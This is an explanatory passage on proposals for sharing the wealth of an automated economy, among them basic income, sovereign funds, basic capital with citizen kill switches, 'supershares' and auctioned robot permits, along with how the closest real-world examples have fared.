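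### From gifts to kill switches

Trammell and Ho arrange the main proposals for sharing the wealth of an automated economy by how much control they give people over the machines. The table also shows what has happened to the closest real examples.

| Form of support | What people control | What has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Nothing | Donors can stop at any time |
| Basic income | Their votes | Inflation ate Iran's payments |
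| Sovereign wealth fund | Their votes, and through the state a say in companies | Alaska's lawmakers ignored the formula |
| Basic capital | Their own shares | Three governments took over pension accounts |
| Basic capital with kill switches | The power to stop some of the machines | Nobody has tried it |

A state that pays a basic income can tax and regulate companies only where they do business, but one that owns shares in them still collects dividends if they move, which would help against the tax competition described earlier. Citizens who own the shares themselves also get these dividends, without relying on the state to pass them on.

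A kill switch would go further by letting people shut down particular machines, much as workers can stop production by striking. Trammell and Ho offer it mainly to show how far the idea could go, and they warn that a badly designed system would put vital infrastructure at risk. As in a strike, one person could stop almost nothing, so millions would have to act together and give up their own income while they did. If only the first generation of machines had switches and output then grew seventeenfold, the switches could stop no more than about 6% of output. A government with armed machines might also take the switches away.

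The case for more control is that a basic income depends on the state continuing to support people, and on companies continuing to obey the state, after people have lost the bargaining power their work gave them. Trammell and Ho think this argument may be too fatalistic, because a society could support such people indefinitely, as rich countries have long supported pensioners.

Alaska gives some support to both views. Its residents have received an unearned dividend for 45 years, but lately it has been about a third of the amount set by the formula. The examples in the table also suggest that a higher place on the scale doesn't guarantee safety. Hungarian savers lost their individual accounts within months, while Norway's fund has done well even though citizens own no individual share of it. Security seems to depend largely on who can change the rules and whether they have to answer to the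 people who would lose.

Trammell and Ho give three reasons why the state might not simply give people cash to buy shares, even if control is valuable. Many people would save too little, because they are used to living on wages and trusting the state. Widely spread ownership also protects everyone, including people who have bought no shares, from a few very powerful owners. And the state can invest, or install safeguards on machines, more cheaply than millions of people acting separately.

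### Proposals in 2026

The United States has made a small start on basic capital. The 2025 tax law that cut Medicaid also created investment accounts for children, with $1,000 from the Treasury for each American child born between 2025 and 2028. The money goes into funds that track the stock market, and the child can't withdraw it before 18. If it grows by 5% a year after inflation, it will be worth about $2,400 by then and could yield about $120 a year, which is far too little to replace a wage.

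Larger schemes have only been proposed. Growiec and colleagues describe a plan by M. B. Garman in which large companies would hand part of their stock to a public fund, which would issue equal "supershares" to everyone. If companies each year handed over 1% of the shares the fund didn't yet own, the public would own about 26% after 30 years. A company couldn't escape by moving its headquarters abroad, because its contribution could depend on its sales in the country. New companies would have to contribute as well.

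People who could sell their shares might soon have none, just as many Chileans emptied their pension accounts when the law let them. Growiec and colleagues therefore want basic capital that nobody can sell or accumulate. In the 1990s the economist John Roemer proposed giving citizens coupons that they could exchange for shares but not for cash. A ban on selling makes holdings last longer, but the state keeps control over them and has to run the system that enforces the ban. That makes the holdings look more like the accounts that governments found easy to take.

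In *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), Thomas Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, propose that countries agree to cap the production of robots and AI chips. Each government would auction permits to build them and share the money equally as a "Citizen's Dividend". Because companies would pay before they built anything, it would be harder for them to avoid paying by hiding profits later. If the United States sold 10 million robot permits a year at $20,000 each, every resident would get about $590 a year. Countries would need to monitor each other closely, because each would gain by secretly building more than its share.

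Taxes on land and energy would be harder to avoid, but they couldn't raise much yet, because natural resources earn less than 5% of income today, according to an estimate that Growiec and colleagues cite. Taxes on consumption could raise more during the transition. They would eventually fail too if most of the economy's output went into building more machines, because people's purchases would then be a small part of that output.

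Permit sales have a different weakness, which is that a permit brings in money once, while the robot may earn money for its owner for decades. If the government paid out everything it received, the dividend would collapse in any year when companies stopped buying permits. If it saved the money instead, it would have a fund much like Alaska's, and people would need a right to the fund's income that the legislature couldn't override.
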